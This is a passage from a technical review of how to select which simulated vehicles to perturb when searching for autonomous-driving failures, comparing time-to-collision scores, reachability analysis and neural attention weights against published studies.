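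Kuchar reports that in some slow encounters the adjustment overshoots and underestimates the time to collision by more than 20 seconds, which can lead the system to give a wrong instruction to climb or descend. Kuchar also tested two formulas that were more accurate, using 200,000 simulated encounters for each condition and altitude band. Against intruders without a collision avoidance system, both formulas lowered the risk in the highest band, where the traffic model contained many slow encounters, but slightly raised the overall risk. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists a later version of TCAS among the systems mandated in Europe.

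### From a score to a selection

A search still needs a rule for turning scores into a list of agents, and the simplest is a threshold. *AgentDrive* classes a time-to-collision below 0.5 seconds as unsafe and one below 1 second as a near-miss. *SG-CADVLM* adds five points for a time-to-collision below 1 second and four for a post-encroachment time below 1.5 seconds. The 2024 intersection study uses a time-to-collision threshold of 1.5 seconds, which *Traffic Conflicts for Road User Safety Studies* also found reasonable.

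None of these thresholds would select any agent in the motorway scene, where the lowest score is 8 seconds. The thresholds come from research on recognising emergencies, whereas a failure search must choose agents while traffic is still flowing normally. A developer could raise the threshold to 10 seconds, but that would select only the lorry.

Top-k selection takes the k agents with the most urgent scores, however mild those scores are. This fixes the size of the search in advance, so the amount of computation is predictable. In *RiskFlow*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2026) rank vehicles by time-to-collision before each run, steer between two and ten of them, and keep the same selection until the run ends. In the motorway scene, k = 1 would select the lorry. With k = 2, the method would also select one of the agents tied at infinity, which could just as easily be a car 200 metres away matching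 the system's speed as A.

Some authors rescale the score to remove the infinities. *Scene-Extrapolation* (2024) uses one divided by time-to-collision, so a leader pulling away scores close to zero. Li and colleagues feed their neural network a risk weight that falls from 1 at impact to 0 at 20 seconds, which would be 0.6 for the lorry and 0 for A. Rescaling makes the scores easier to average but does not break ties between agents.

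A program can also predict everyone's path over the next few seconds and keep each agent's lowest time-to-collision, rather than score a single moment. This would bring in A if its predicted path included slowing down for the lorry. Hayward favoured the lowest value over the whole encounter, and *AgentDrive* uses the same minimum for a complete run. The minimum does not reflect how long the danger lasted. Westhofen and colleagues describe two alternatives: the total time below a threshold, and a version that also counts how far below it the score fell. They see no such summary as best in general and ask for experiments to compare them.

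The intersection study takes the worst value over all vehicles and time steps, which is a sensible way to compare whole scenarios, but pruning requires a separate value for each agent. Even then, each value describes only one pair of vehicles, so the score for a car at the head of a queue does not reflect the braking it could cause behind it.

### How well the scores predict simulated failures

*Virtual Roads, Smarter Safety* (2025) tested how well time-to-collision predicts the timing of a crash by simulating eight collisions in detail. In one rear-end crash, the ordinary formula gave 1.60 seconds, but the simulated collision came after 1.06 seconds, a third sooner. Every scenario ended in a collision by design, so the experiment cannot show how often a low score is a false alarm.

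*Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) makes a small comparison using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in scenarios with a vehicle and a pedestrian. The vehicle's behaviour was high-risk for over 95% of the second half of the run in a challenging scenario, and for under 15% in an unchallenging one. The study links greater disagreement with the rules to collisions, but it does not test choosing between agents because there was only one pedestrian.

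*Causal Composition Diffusion Model for Closed-loop Traffic Generation* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing how vehicles are selected. Its program, CCDiff, generates traffic and steers chosen vehicles towards collisions. CCDiff links two vehicles if their time-to-collision is at most 3 seconds, and weights the links by attention, a neural network's learned estimate of which vehicles matter to each other. It then ranks vehicles by how often they appear in tightly linked groups. Lin and colleagues compared this ranking with one based on distance and one made by people, using 100 scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded real driving. The table gives the share of scenes with at least one collision.

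| Vehicles steered | Time-to-collision and attention | Distance | Human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | 33% | 34% |
| 5 | 46% | 37% | 31% |
| 10 | 49% | 39% | 33% |
| All | 51% | 36% | 33% |

Time-to-collision with attention did best in every row, but the last row casts doubt on whether the ranking explains its lead. When the program steers every vehicle, the ranking cannot affect which ones it selects, yet the gap between the time-to-collision and distance versions was 15 percentage points, wider than with five vehicles. Either the versions differed in something besides the selection, or chance played a large part. The nine-point lead at five vehicles is a difference of nine scenes out of 100.

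Lin and colleagues also tested whether the number of tightly linked groups in a scene correlated with collisions. The correlation was 0.49 for links based on time-to-collision, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation between scenes, and 0.01 for links based on distance. A program generated the scenes, and if it steered vehicles chosen by time-to-collision, we would expect some correlation. The study counted collisions between any two vehicles and did not treat a particular car as the system under test. The result is therefore mild evidence that closing speed carries information that distance lacks, but it doesn't show how many of one system's failures a search would miss if it perturbed only selected agents.

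The figures from Li and colleagues need similar caution. On 100 nuScenes scenes, their full method produced collisions in 39% of scenes with two steered vehicles, 46% with five and 41% with ten. When they turned off all steering, their generator produced collisions in 49% of scenes with five vehicles under its control. Adding only the instruction to approach other vehicles lowered the rate for every number of vehicles they tried, including to 45% with five. Many of the collisions must have come from the generator's ordinary driving, so the rates are weak evidence about whether time-to-collision picked the right vehicles or whether five well-chosen vehicles are enough.

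## Reachability: which agents could interfere at all

Time-to-collision misses the danger from car A because it assumes that both vehicles carry on as they are. Reachability analysis instead works out everywhere that an agent and the system under test could physically get to. If the two can never be in the same place at the same time, they cannot collide, which is a reason not to perturb that agent.

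### Forward reachable sets

An agent's forward reachable set at time t contains every state it could be in t seconds from now, given its present state and the limits on its acceleration and steering. A state includes position, heading and speed, but a collision check needs only the occupancy set, which is the ground the vehicle's body could cover.

The pruning test divides the horizon into short intervals. For each interval, the program calculates the occupancy sets of the agent and of the system under test. If the sets overlap in any interval, the search keeps the agent; otherwise, it drops the agent. The test must compare the sets within each interval because two cars can cross the same junction seven seconds apart with no chance of meeting. Checking only single instants could miss collisions, since fast vehicles could pass through each other between checks.

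The simplest occupancy set assumes only that the agent's acceleration never exceeds some maximum a in any direction. Ignoring the vehicle's size, the set after time t is a circle whose centre moves at the agent's present velocity and whose radius is ½at². If a is 8 m/s², the radius is 4 metres after one second, which is more than the width of a lane, and 36 metres after three.

Althoff and Magdici (2016), in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks*, tighten this circle with further limits. They assume that vehicles do not reverse or leave the road, that engine power limits acceleration at high speed, and that nobody exceeds a chosen top speed. They compute two overestimates of the reachable region, one from the acceleration limit and one from the speed and power limits, then keep only the part of the road in both. The result contains every place the vehicle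 could reach under these assumptions, and possibly some it could not.

The extra limits matter most over long periods. After ten seconds, the circle for a car that started at 25 m/s has a radius of 400 metres and extends 150 metres behind the starting point. A car that cannot reverse would be at least 39 metres ahead of that point, since that is its stopping distance when braking at 8 m/s².

Althoff and Magdici designed the method for a self-driving car that checks its planned path against the predicted sets while it drives. They compared the predictions with recorded traffic and a detailed vehicle model, and found no behaviour outside the predicted sets. Recorded drivers seldom brake or swerve as hard as they can, so the recordings are a fairly weak test.

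Some of the limits come from traffic law, which agents may break during a failure search. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a prediction tool based on this method, drops an assumption about a road user as soon as it detects a violation. That is too late for pruning, which would already have excluded the agent before it could commit the violation. A developer should therefore leave out any rule that a permitted disturbance could break before pruning begins. If the system under test is a black box, it needs equally loose limits, because it cannot be assumed to stay in its lane.

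*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) extends the predictions to road users hidden from the car's sensors. Pruning does not require this extension, because every agent's position is available in the simulator.

### Backward reachable sets and the value function

A program can also start from the collision and work back to all the situations that could lead to it. Bansal, Chen and colleagues' tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) defines the backward reachable set as the states from which the vehicles can reach a target, such as a collision, at exactly the end of the horizon. The backward reachable tube is the set of states from which they can reach it at any time within the horizon. Safety analysis normally needs the tube. The tube is practical because a program can calculate it once for a pair of vehicles,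 store it as a table, and look up each agent in turn.

The Hamilton-Jacobi method finds the tube by calculating a value function, V(z, t). Here z is the state of the two vehicles relative to each other, and t runs from minus the horizon up to zero, so t = −3 means that three seconds remain. V is the smallest separation that would occur in the remaining time, under a chosen assumption about how the vehicles behave. If V is negative, the vehicles can collide. Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, use this form of the equation:

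∂V/∂t + min{0, H} = 0, with V(z, 0) = ℓ(z)

H = min over u_S, min over u_A, of ∇V · f(z, u_S, u_A)

- ℓ(z) is the distance between the two vehicles now, with a negative sign if they overlap.
- u_S and u_A are the steering and acceleration of the system under test and of the agent.
- f is the rate at which the state changes under those controls.
- ∇V is how much V changes for a small change in each part of the state, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the vehicles move.
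- The two minimisations pick the controls that make V fall fastest.
- ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes with t when the starting state stays the same.
- The min{0, H} ensures that a longer horizon never raises V, so an early collision still counts even if the vehicles would have separated by the end.

The solver starts at t = 0, where V is the present distance, and steps backwards in time. Suppose the system can only hold its speed and A, 20 metres ahead, can brake at 8 m/s². V is then 16 metres with one second left, 4 metres with two, and below zero with more than about 2.2.

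### Whether the system tries to escape

Under the cooperative assumption in the equation above, both vehicles steer towards a collision. Much work on safe control instead makes a worst-case assumption, in which the agent tries to cause a collision and the system does its best to prevent one. In the equation, only "min over u_S" changes, to "max over u_S". Bansal and colleagues treat the problem as a two-player game and give the attacker the advantage of reacting instantly to the defender.

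The tube for an escaping system contains only the situations in which the agent can force a crash, while the tube for a cooperating system contains every situation in which a crash is possible. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) describes the first tube as the set from which failure is inevitable despite the best possible control.

Pruning needs the cooperative version, because the search is meant to find crashes that the system could have avoided. In the earlier braking example, the system took a second to react and hit A, but a perfect driver with the same brakes and no delay would have stopped 7 metres short. If A could only brake, a worst-case test would therefore drop it, and the search would miss a failure that engineers can fix.

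If the sets are exact, the cooperative tube keeps the same agents as the forward test. Both keep an agent whenever some pair of motions would put the two vehicles in the same place at the same time. A developer could tighten either test by assuming, say, that the system always brakes within a second of seeing a hazard, but that assumption is part of what the failure search is meant to check.

### Perception zones

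Topan and colleagues use the term "perception zone" for the region containing the objects that a self-driving car's perception software has to get right. A zone is complete if it contains every safety-critical object, and sound if it contains nothing else. They require completeness and accept some loss of soundness. The same priorities apply when pruning agents from the search, because dropping a dangerous agent makes the search miss failures, while keeping a harmless one only wastes computation.

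Topan and colleagues experimented with phantom vehicles, which the software reports but which do not exist. A phantom can make a car brake hard for no reason, and a driver behind may then run into it. They assumed that the car could do anything during a half-second reaction time, then braked at 3.5 m/s² while steering freely. They counted a phantom as critical if a real vehicle in its place, moving in any way, could have collided with the car before the car stopped. Because the calculation runs backwards in time, they solved the braking phase first and started the reaction phase from that result.

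They then ran an existing detector on the nuScenes recordings, which produced 4,644 phantoms. Only 35 lay inside the perception zone. A circle around the car, with a radius based on its stopping distance, contained 305 phantoms, but 13 of the 35 critical ones were outside it. Those 13 were presumably further away but had headings and speeds that could bring them into the car's path.

This is good evidence that a distance cut-off is a poor substitute for reachability, at least for phantoms. It is weaker evidence about how many real vehicles a pruning test could drop, since phantoms may not appear in the same places as traffic or move the same way. The calculation also capped speeds at 20 m/s, and even from that speed the car stops in just over six seconds. Topan and colleagues did not simulate the resulting drives, and they say such experiments are still needed.

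### How the sets grow with the horizon

Suppose the system drives at a constant 25 m/s and a car ahead, also at 25 m/s, brakes at 8 m/s². While the car brakes, the system gains 4T² metres on it in T seconds. The car stops after 3.1 seconds, having travelled 39 metres, and the system then gains 25 metres every second. The system can therefore reach the car from 36 metres back in three seconds, and from 250 − 39 = 211 metres back in ten. The table gives the largest starting gap that allows a collision, for this car and some other agents.

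| Agent and its motion | 3 s | 5 s | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead at 25 m/s, brakes at 8 m/s² | 36 m | 86 m | 211 m |
| Lorry ahead at 10 m/s, brakes at 8 m/s² | 69 m | 119 m | 244 m |
| Car behind holds 25 m/s while the system brakes at 6 m/s² | 27 m | 73 m | 198 m |
| Oncoming car holds 25 m/s, no central barrier | 150 m | 250 m | 500 m |

In the motorway scene, a three-second horizon keeps only A, C and D. The test removes the other seventeen agents because the lorry is 120 metres away and the rest are further. A five-second horizon only just excludes the lorry. With a ten-second horizon, the lorry is well within range, as is almost any car within 200 metres, in any lane. If the search can also make cars accelerate, the range is even longer. A cautious test is therefore most useful over horizons so short that many failures would not have time to develop.

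*Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes* (2025) also argues that worst-case prediction tends to be too conservative for path planning. Althoff and Magdici address this with two horizons. Their car plans several seconds ahead using ordinary predictions, but guarantees safety only for the first part of the plan and the emergency manoeuvre that would follow it. A failure search could likewise use a three-second horizon and repeat the test every second. It would then add a distant car to the list only when a collision was possible within three seconds, which is too late for failures that require the car to change speed earlier.

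Another remedy is to use the limits of the permitted disturbances instead of the vehicle's limits. If no car ahead can brake harder than 3 m/s², the 36 metres in the table become 13.5, and the 211 become 146. But cars in the ordinary traffic model may brake harder than that without any disturbance, for instance when someone cuts in, so the limit has to cover this braking too.

A developer who knows the system's planned manoeuvre can shrink the sets further. *Refining Obstacle Perception Safety Zones via Maneuver-Based Decomposition* (Topan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) counts a situation only if the car can collide with the other vehicle and still have time to complete a given manoeuvre. Its program works backwards from each possible collision time in the horizon and combines the results. This reduced the zone to 30% of its original volume for a lane change and 24% for a right-angle turn.

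Topan and colleagues checked the smaller zones in 22,944 simulated trials in which another vehicle chased the car. For the lane change, no collision started from outside the zone. For the turn, such collisions made up 0.2% of the trials, and they attribute these to numerical errors such as those from a coarse grid. Adding a margin of 1.34 metres to the zone would have included them all. More than half of the trials that started inside a zone ended without a collision, partly because each trial tried only one path for the car.

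Reachability is harder to use in failure search because disturbances change the system's plan. When A brakes, a plan to stay in lane can become a lane change within a second. A program would have to combine the zones for every manoeuvre that a disturbance could provoke, so it would exclude fewer agents.

Vehicles that block one another can also shrink the sets. On a road with one lane in each direction, a fast car cannot get past the slow lorry in front of it, so Koschi and Althoff, in *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, remove the part of the car's set that lies beyond the lorry's. In one of their examples, this allowed a self-driving car to overtake safely where the untrimmed sets had ruled it out. The benefit was substantial only in some cases, such as on slippery roads. They did not extend the method to roads with several lanes in each direction, where cars can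 overtake, so it would not help in the motorway scene.

### Ranking agents by drivable area

The overlap test separates agents that can reach the system from those that can't, but it doesn't rank the ones that can. One way to rank them is to measure how much room each leaves for the system. *Automatic Generation of Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Collision Avoidance of Road Vehicles* (Althoff and Lutz, 2018) defines the drivable area as the part of the road that a car could occupy at a given time without a collision, excluding any state from which a crash is inevitable. When this area is small, the car has few ways to avoid a collision.

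Their program makes recorded traffic scenes harder by shrinking the drivable area. It changes one starting value slightly, such as the speed of one car, recalculates the area, and divides the change in area by the change in that value. After doing this for every starting value of every vehicle, it assumes that the separate effects add up and solves for the combination of changes that brings the area closest to a small target. If that leaves no drivable area, it moves the most influential value part of the way back until some area reappears.

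Althoff and Lutz tried this on three scenes, which took between 0.4 and 35 seconds each. In a Munich street where a parked car blocked one lane, the program pushed the vehicles in the other lane closer together, leaving only a narrow gap to slip into. It also raised the tested car's starting speed in all three scenes, so some of the added danger did not come from other agents. In the simplest scene, which contained only a stationary obstacle, the speed rose from 20 to 44.8 m/s, or 161 km/h. The study reports how much room remained, but no crash rates for any driving system.

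Each vehicle's effect on the drivable area could still serve as a score for pruning. A takes away room in the slow lane when it brakes, and C takes away room in the middle lane when it drifts, so both should score above zero even though neither can cause the crash alone. Althoff and Lutz did not test this use. They changed only the vehicles' starting positions and speeds, and left changes to later movements for future work. Adding up separate effects can also mislead, because two cars that block the same gap would each be scored for closing it.

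### What a dropped agent can still do

If the overlap test drops an agent, it guarantees only that the agent cannot collide with the system under test within the horizon, as long as both vehicles keep to the motion limits used in the calculation.

As Topan and colleagues explain, the test still holds in heavy traffic, even though it considers only two vehicles at a time. Suppose twenty agents act in some combination that ends with one of them hitting the system. If that agent and the system made the same movements without the other nineteen agents present, they would still collide, so the test would have kept that agent. Other traffic can only restrict how the two vehicles move, unless it pushes one of them beyond its normal limits, as when a crash shunts a car forward.

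The guarantee does not rule out crashes that a dropped agent causes through another agent. Suppose another car, E, is 45 metres ahead of the system at 25 m/s, with A between them. A three-second horizon reaches only 36 metres, so the test drops E. If E brakes at 8 m/s² and the traffic model makes A do the same 0.3 seconds later, the system hits A just before the three seconds end. The system never touches E, as guaranteed, but it would not have crashed if E had not braked.

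In this case the search may lose very little, because it can still make A brake directly. It loses more when one action provokes several reactions. Suppose E's braking makes A brake and another car swerve, and the crash needs both. If hard braking has a probability of 0.001, disturbing E alone produces the crash with one disturbance of that probability. If the search can't disturb E, it has to disturb both other cars, and if the swerve is equally rare, the combined probability is one in a million, which makes the crash look a thousand times less likely than it is. If the search can make cars brake but not swerve, it cannot reproduce the crash at all.

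A dropped agent can also contribute to a failure by influencing the system's decisions. Lorry B is out of reach with a three-second horizon, but the system may see it, start moving into the middle lane and hit C.

To include all these effects, a program would have to calculate reachability for all the vehicles together and model how they react to one another. Topan and colleagues describe a pair of cars with five variables, and each extra car adds four. Three cars therefore need nine variables, and a grid with only 15 points per variable would have 38 billion points, compared with 7.2 million in their calculation for a pair. Koschi and Althoff add that precise models of how drivers influence one another are typically unknown.

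A test that needs less computation could follow chains of influence. It would start with the agents that can reach the system, add any agent whose behaviour could affect theirs or the system's own decisions within the horizon, and repeat until the list stopped growing. The developer would need to know what each agent's traffic model responds to and how far away the system can detect other agents. Under the intelligent driver model, for example, A responds to E, the car in front of it, so E joins the list, as does any car that E is following. The list could soon include nearly every agent. If each car reacts one time step after the car ahead, and a step lasts 0.18 seconds, a disturbance can pass down a queue of sixteen cars in three seconds.

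### Computation and learned approximations

Forward prediction is fast enough to run while driving. Althoff and Magdici's program runs in a fraction of the time span it predicts, and it can process the vehicles in parallel. The Hamilton-Jacobi calculation takes much more computation because the number of grid points multiplies with every added variable. Topan and colleagues put the practical limit at about seven variables. Their table for a pair of cars took 228 seconds to calculate, and each lookup takes 4.5 milliseconds, so checking twenty agents would take less than a tenth of a second. The tables for specific manoeuvres took 465 and 979 seconds. A developer can reuse a table in every run, as long as it covers the speeds and disturbances in the test.

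Larger problems need approximations. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split some systems, including a ten-variable drone model, into smaller parts. They also report early neural networks that approximated the value function for systems with two or three variables using less memory than a grid. DeepReach, a later method, uses a neural network for systems too large for a grid, and *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) builds on it to provide formal guarantees. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) constructs safe sets from recorded movements. For mobile robots, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) trains a function that estimates safety from the robot's current observations or the tracked positions of obstacles, without repeating the reachability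 calculation each time.

These learned methods are designed mainly to keep a robot or vehicle safe, so they typically look for situations in which it can no longer escape. To use them for pruning, a developer would have to train them on the cooperative version. Overestimating V is worse than underestimating it, because the developer could then drop an agent that could hit the system. To guard against this, the developer could keep every agent whose V is below some positive margin. A margin of 1.34 metres was enough for the turning manoeuvre because all the errors were close to the edge of the zone, but a neural network's errors may be larger and farther from the edge.

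## Attention scores as a guide to which agents matter

Reachability can show which agents are able to hit the system under test, but not which ones the system responds to. If the system plans with a neural network, the network may already contain some of that information. Many driving networks use attention, a mechanism that gives each surrounding agent a weight at every decision. A search could perturb the agents with the highest weights, without running extra simulations to choose them.

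### How a network assigns attention

Leurent and Mercat (2019), in *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, trained a network to drive a simulated car across a junction with up to 15 vehicles in view. From each vehicle's position, heading and speed, the network calculates two lists of numbers: a key, which describes the vehicle for matching, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. From the tested car's own state it calculates a query, which represents what to look for. Multiplying the query and a key entry by entry, adding up the products and dividing by the square root of the number of entries gives that vehicle's raw score. The softmax function then turns the raw scores s₁ to sₙ into weights:

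αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

The network multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results and bases its decision on the total. It learns how to calculate queries, keys and values by trial and error as part of learning to drive, without labels showing which vehicles are important.

The weights add to one, so each agent's weight depends on which other agents are in the scene. The table shows a scene with three agents whose raw scores are 2, 1 and 0, and then the same scene with an exact copy of the first agent added.

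| Agent | Raw score | Weight | Weight after adding the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Copy of the first | 2 | – | 0.40 |
| Second | 1 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The first agent is as dangerous as before, but its weight has dropped from 0.67 to 0.40. A search that perturbs every agent with a weight above 0.5 would select the first agent in the first scene and no agents in the second. Adding agents can only lower the weights of the agents already present, so a fixed threshold will tend to select fewer agents as traffic gets denser.

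The ratio between two agents' weights does not change, so rankings and ratios are safer to use. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026) lists the agents from highest to lowest weight and cuts the list at the first drop by more than a chosen factor. With a factor of 2, this rule keeps the first agent in the original scene and both that agent and its copy in the larger one.

The softmax weights also sum to 1 when no agent matters. Raw scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same weights as before, 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a variant with an extra null option that can absorb the weight. If the null option has a raw score of zero, the three agents share 0.92 of the weight when their scores are 2, 1 and 0, but only 0.0005 when their scores are −8, −9 and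 −10.

Without a null option, networks often put spare attention weight on an uninformative input, called an attention sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that this is sometimes unavoidable, using a task where the network must output an average of the earlier inputs when a trigger appears and zero otherwise. A single-layer softmax network can approach perfect accuracy only by putting nearly all its attention weight on a fixed, uninformative input whenever there is no trigger. A network whose attention weights need not add up to one can solve the same task without a sink.

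Leurent and Mercat's network can put attention weight on the tested car itself, and does so once the junction is clear. If a network can attend only to other agents, some of them must receive high weights no matter how safe the scene is.

### Hazard and colleagues' test on recorded traffic

In *Importance is in your attention* (2022), Hazard, Bhagat and colleagues proposed using attention to decide which agents should get most of a planner's computing time. They used LaneGCN, a network that predicts the paths of all the vehicles in a scene, including the self-driving car. An agent's score is the length of the vector it contributes to the network's representation of the self-driving car. LaneGCN does not use softmax at this step, but Hazard and colleagues normalised the scores afterwards, so an agent's score probably still depends on which other agents are present.

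The researchers used no human labels, because labels are expensive and subjective. They took 2,000 recorded scenes, removed one agent at a time, and measured how far the car's predicted path over the next eight seconds moved. The correlation between an agent's attention score and the change in path was 0.48 for the highest-scoring agent in each scene, 0.34 for the second, and 0.21 for the third. A correlation of 0.48 would normally mean that the score accounts for about 23% of the variation in the path change, but the paper gives 13% without explaining the difference.

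This is modest evidence that attention measures influence, and weaker evidence that it is a good way to choose agents. The correlations compare the top agents of different scenes, so they do not show whether the top agent mattered more than the fifth agent in the same scene, which is the comparison needed to choose between them. Hazard and colleagues also did not compare attention with distance, time-to-collision or any other score. Most of the attention went to vehicles directly in front of the car and very little to those behind, so choosing the vehicle ahead might have worked about as well. In the motorway scene, such a network would probably rank car A high and car D, 15 metres behind, low.

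### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had already debated what attention weights mean in networks that process text. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested the common assumption that the words with the highest weights are responsible for the network's answer. Most of its experiments used recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry information forward from each word to the next.

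They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: how much the output changes when the word is removed, and how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word's representation. On film reviews, attention's rank correlation was about 0.3 with removal and 0.37 with sensitivity, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with sensitivity rose to about 0.65.

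Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the output almost the same. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but the network's prediction was the same with nearly all the weight on "was". They concluded that highlighting the words with high weights can give a misleading account of why the network produced its output.

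Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A network learns its weights together with everything else, they argued, so weights that someone has imposed on one text at a time do not show what a working network could have learned. They ran four experiments of their own:

- They trained networks with equal weights on every word. On two news datasets these did almost as well as networks with attention, so altering the weights there could not show much.
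- They retrained the same network from eight random starting points, to see how much attention varies without any interference. On one medical dataset it already varied a great deal.
- They gave the attention weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, this raised its score to 0.905, compared with 0.863 for equal weights.
- They trained whole networks to give the same answers as the original with different attention. This worked on some datasets, but the weights differed less than Jain and Wallace's had. On film reviews, the simpler network scored only 0.700 with these weights.

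The third and fourth experiments are good evidence that trained attention contains information about which words matter. But Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that nobody should treat attention as the only correct explanation of a decision, because alternative attention weights exist.

The weak correlation between attention and the effect of removing an input is undisputed, and it matters most for choosing agents because it suggests that a search guided by attention would often pick the wrong ones. Whether other weights would have led to the same plan matters little, since the search uses the weights that the network actually produces.

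### Values, heads and layers

Later research has explained much of the gap between an input's weight and its influence. One reason is that the weight is only part of what an input contributes. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure the contribution of an input as

weight × (length of its value vector ÷ length of the output vector) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the value vector and the output. An input with a large weight contributes little if its value vector is short or at right angles to the output, and it opposes the output if the cosine is negative. Suppose that the three agents with weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have values that are single numbers: 0.1, 3 and 0. The first agent then adds 0.07 to the total and the second adds 0.73, so the second contributes eleven times as much with about a third of the weight.

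Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested their measure on four language models by blocking the inputs it ranked highest and measuring how much worse the predictions became. Their measure identified the important inputs better than any of the attention-based scores they tried, and raw attention weights did worst. The direction of the value vectors mattered more than their length. Hazard and colleagues' score includes the length but not the direction, so two agents that pull the plan in opposite directions could both score high while largely cancelling each other out.

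Attention networks usually have several heads, each of which calculates its own set of weights. In Leurent and Mercat's network, one head covered vehicles coming from the left and the other covered those in front and to the right. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) averages the weights over all heads to get one importance score per agent. Averaging can give a low score to an agent that only one head weights heavily. With eight heads, an agent with a weight of 0.9 in one head and zero in the rest scores 0.11, lower than an agent with a weight of 0.2 in every head.

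Stacking attention layers also makes the weights harder to interpret, because each layer mixes information between agents. By the last layer, the position in the network that began as car A may also hold information about lorry B, so a high weight there could reflect either vehicle. Jain and Wallace suspected that similar mixing explained the poor results for their recurrent networks. Attention rollout is meant to trace the weights back to the original inputs by multiplying the weights of successive layers, with an allowance for information that skips a layer. It is not clearly better. In the image tests in *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), which removed patches of a picture in order of importance, rollout scored lowest of the four methods compared.

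Attention can still be a useful guide in some networks. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) reports that removing the image regions with the most attention lowered a network's confidence about five times as much as removing random regions. Researchers therefore need to test how far they can trust attention in each kind of network, including driving networks.

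### Tests on driving networks

Several of these tests use PlanT, a driving network whose input is a list of nearby objects, so every object has its own attention weights. *PlanT* (2022) adds up these weights over all layers and heads. In one test, a rule-based driver that saw only the vehicle with the highest total at each moment kept 96.8% of its usual driving score. One well-chosen vehicle at a time is therefore enough for ordinary driving, but the test does not rule out danger from the other vehicles if they do something unexpected. The network sometimes gave the most attention to a car close behind and missed the vehicle that mattered, though the car behind may still be worth perturbing in a failure search.

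*Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving* (Gupta, Biswas and colleagues, 2023) compares attention scores with human judgement. At least five people with US driving licences watched each of 409 short clips of simulated driving and said which vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for if they had to take over the car. The researchers compared several rankings with these answers using average precision, which is 1 for a ranking that puts every important object first. PlanT's attention scored 0.572, ranking by distance scored 0.630, and their own method, which alters vehicles' movements and examines the consequences, scored 0.710. They attribute PlanT's result partly to its short planning horizon, which makes it focus on the few nearest objects. The human labels included objects that might become dangerous, which makes them more relevant to a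 failure search than labels of present influence would be.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez ran the most direct test, using the newer PlanT 2.0 and more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They removed each object in turn and counted it as relevant if the planned speed changed by more than 2 m/s or the planned path moved by more than 1.5 metres on average. They set these limits high because listing the objects in a different order could change the plan by nearly that much. The table gives their results for attention summed over all layers and heads. The first two columns of figures show the share of relevant objects found using attention, and the last shows how often a single selected object was relevant.

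| Road | Found, one relevant object | Found, two relevant objects | Selected object was relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lane each way, straight | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Several lanes each way, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| One lane each way, junction | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Several lanes each way, junction | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

The first two columns use a lenient cut-off and the last uses a strict one, so no single setting achieves all these figures. The low figures in the last column matter less for pruning than missed agents do, and may be partly due to the high limits, under which an object with a moderate effect on the plan counts as irrelevant.

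The results for scenes with two relevant objects are more worrying. Attention found 48.6% of these objects, so it found both in at most 48.6% of the scenes, and probably in far fewer. In one example, two slow vehicles blocked both lanes ahead of the car, and attention picked out only the one in the car's own lane. The joint failure involving cars A and C has a similar structure, so attention might select A and miss C. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that the network focuses on the vehicle directly ahead because it learned to imitate a driver that sets its speed by that vehicle.

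They also compared ways of combining the weights. Using only the last layer gave the worst results at every cut-off. Summing found more of the relevant objects, while rollout selected fewer irrelevant ones. Hazard and colleagues had found little difference among the last layer, the average and the maximum. But their network had only two attention layers, compared with eight in PlanT 2.0.

How a network was trained also affects its attention. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) compared driving networks with the same design and training data but different rewards. In the network penalized for low time-to-collision, the correlation between collision risk and attention to other vehicles during a drive averaged 0.29 over the 31 scenes in which risk varied enough to measure it. In several scenes, attention in this network and in one trained without the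 penalty changed in opposite directions as risk rose, although both drove about equally well. Risk was measured as time-to-collision at constant speed, which would miss the danger from car A. The study also summed attention over the eight nearest agents, so the result does not show whether the most dangerous one received the most.

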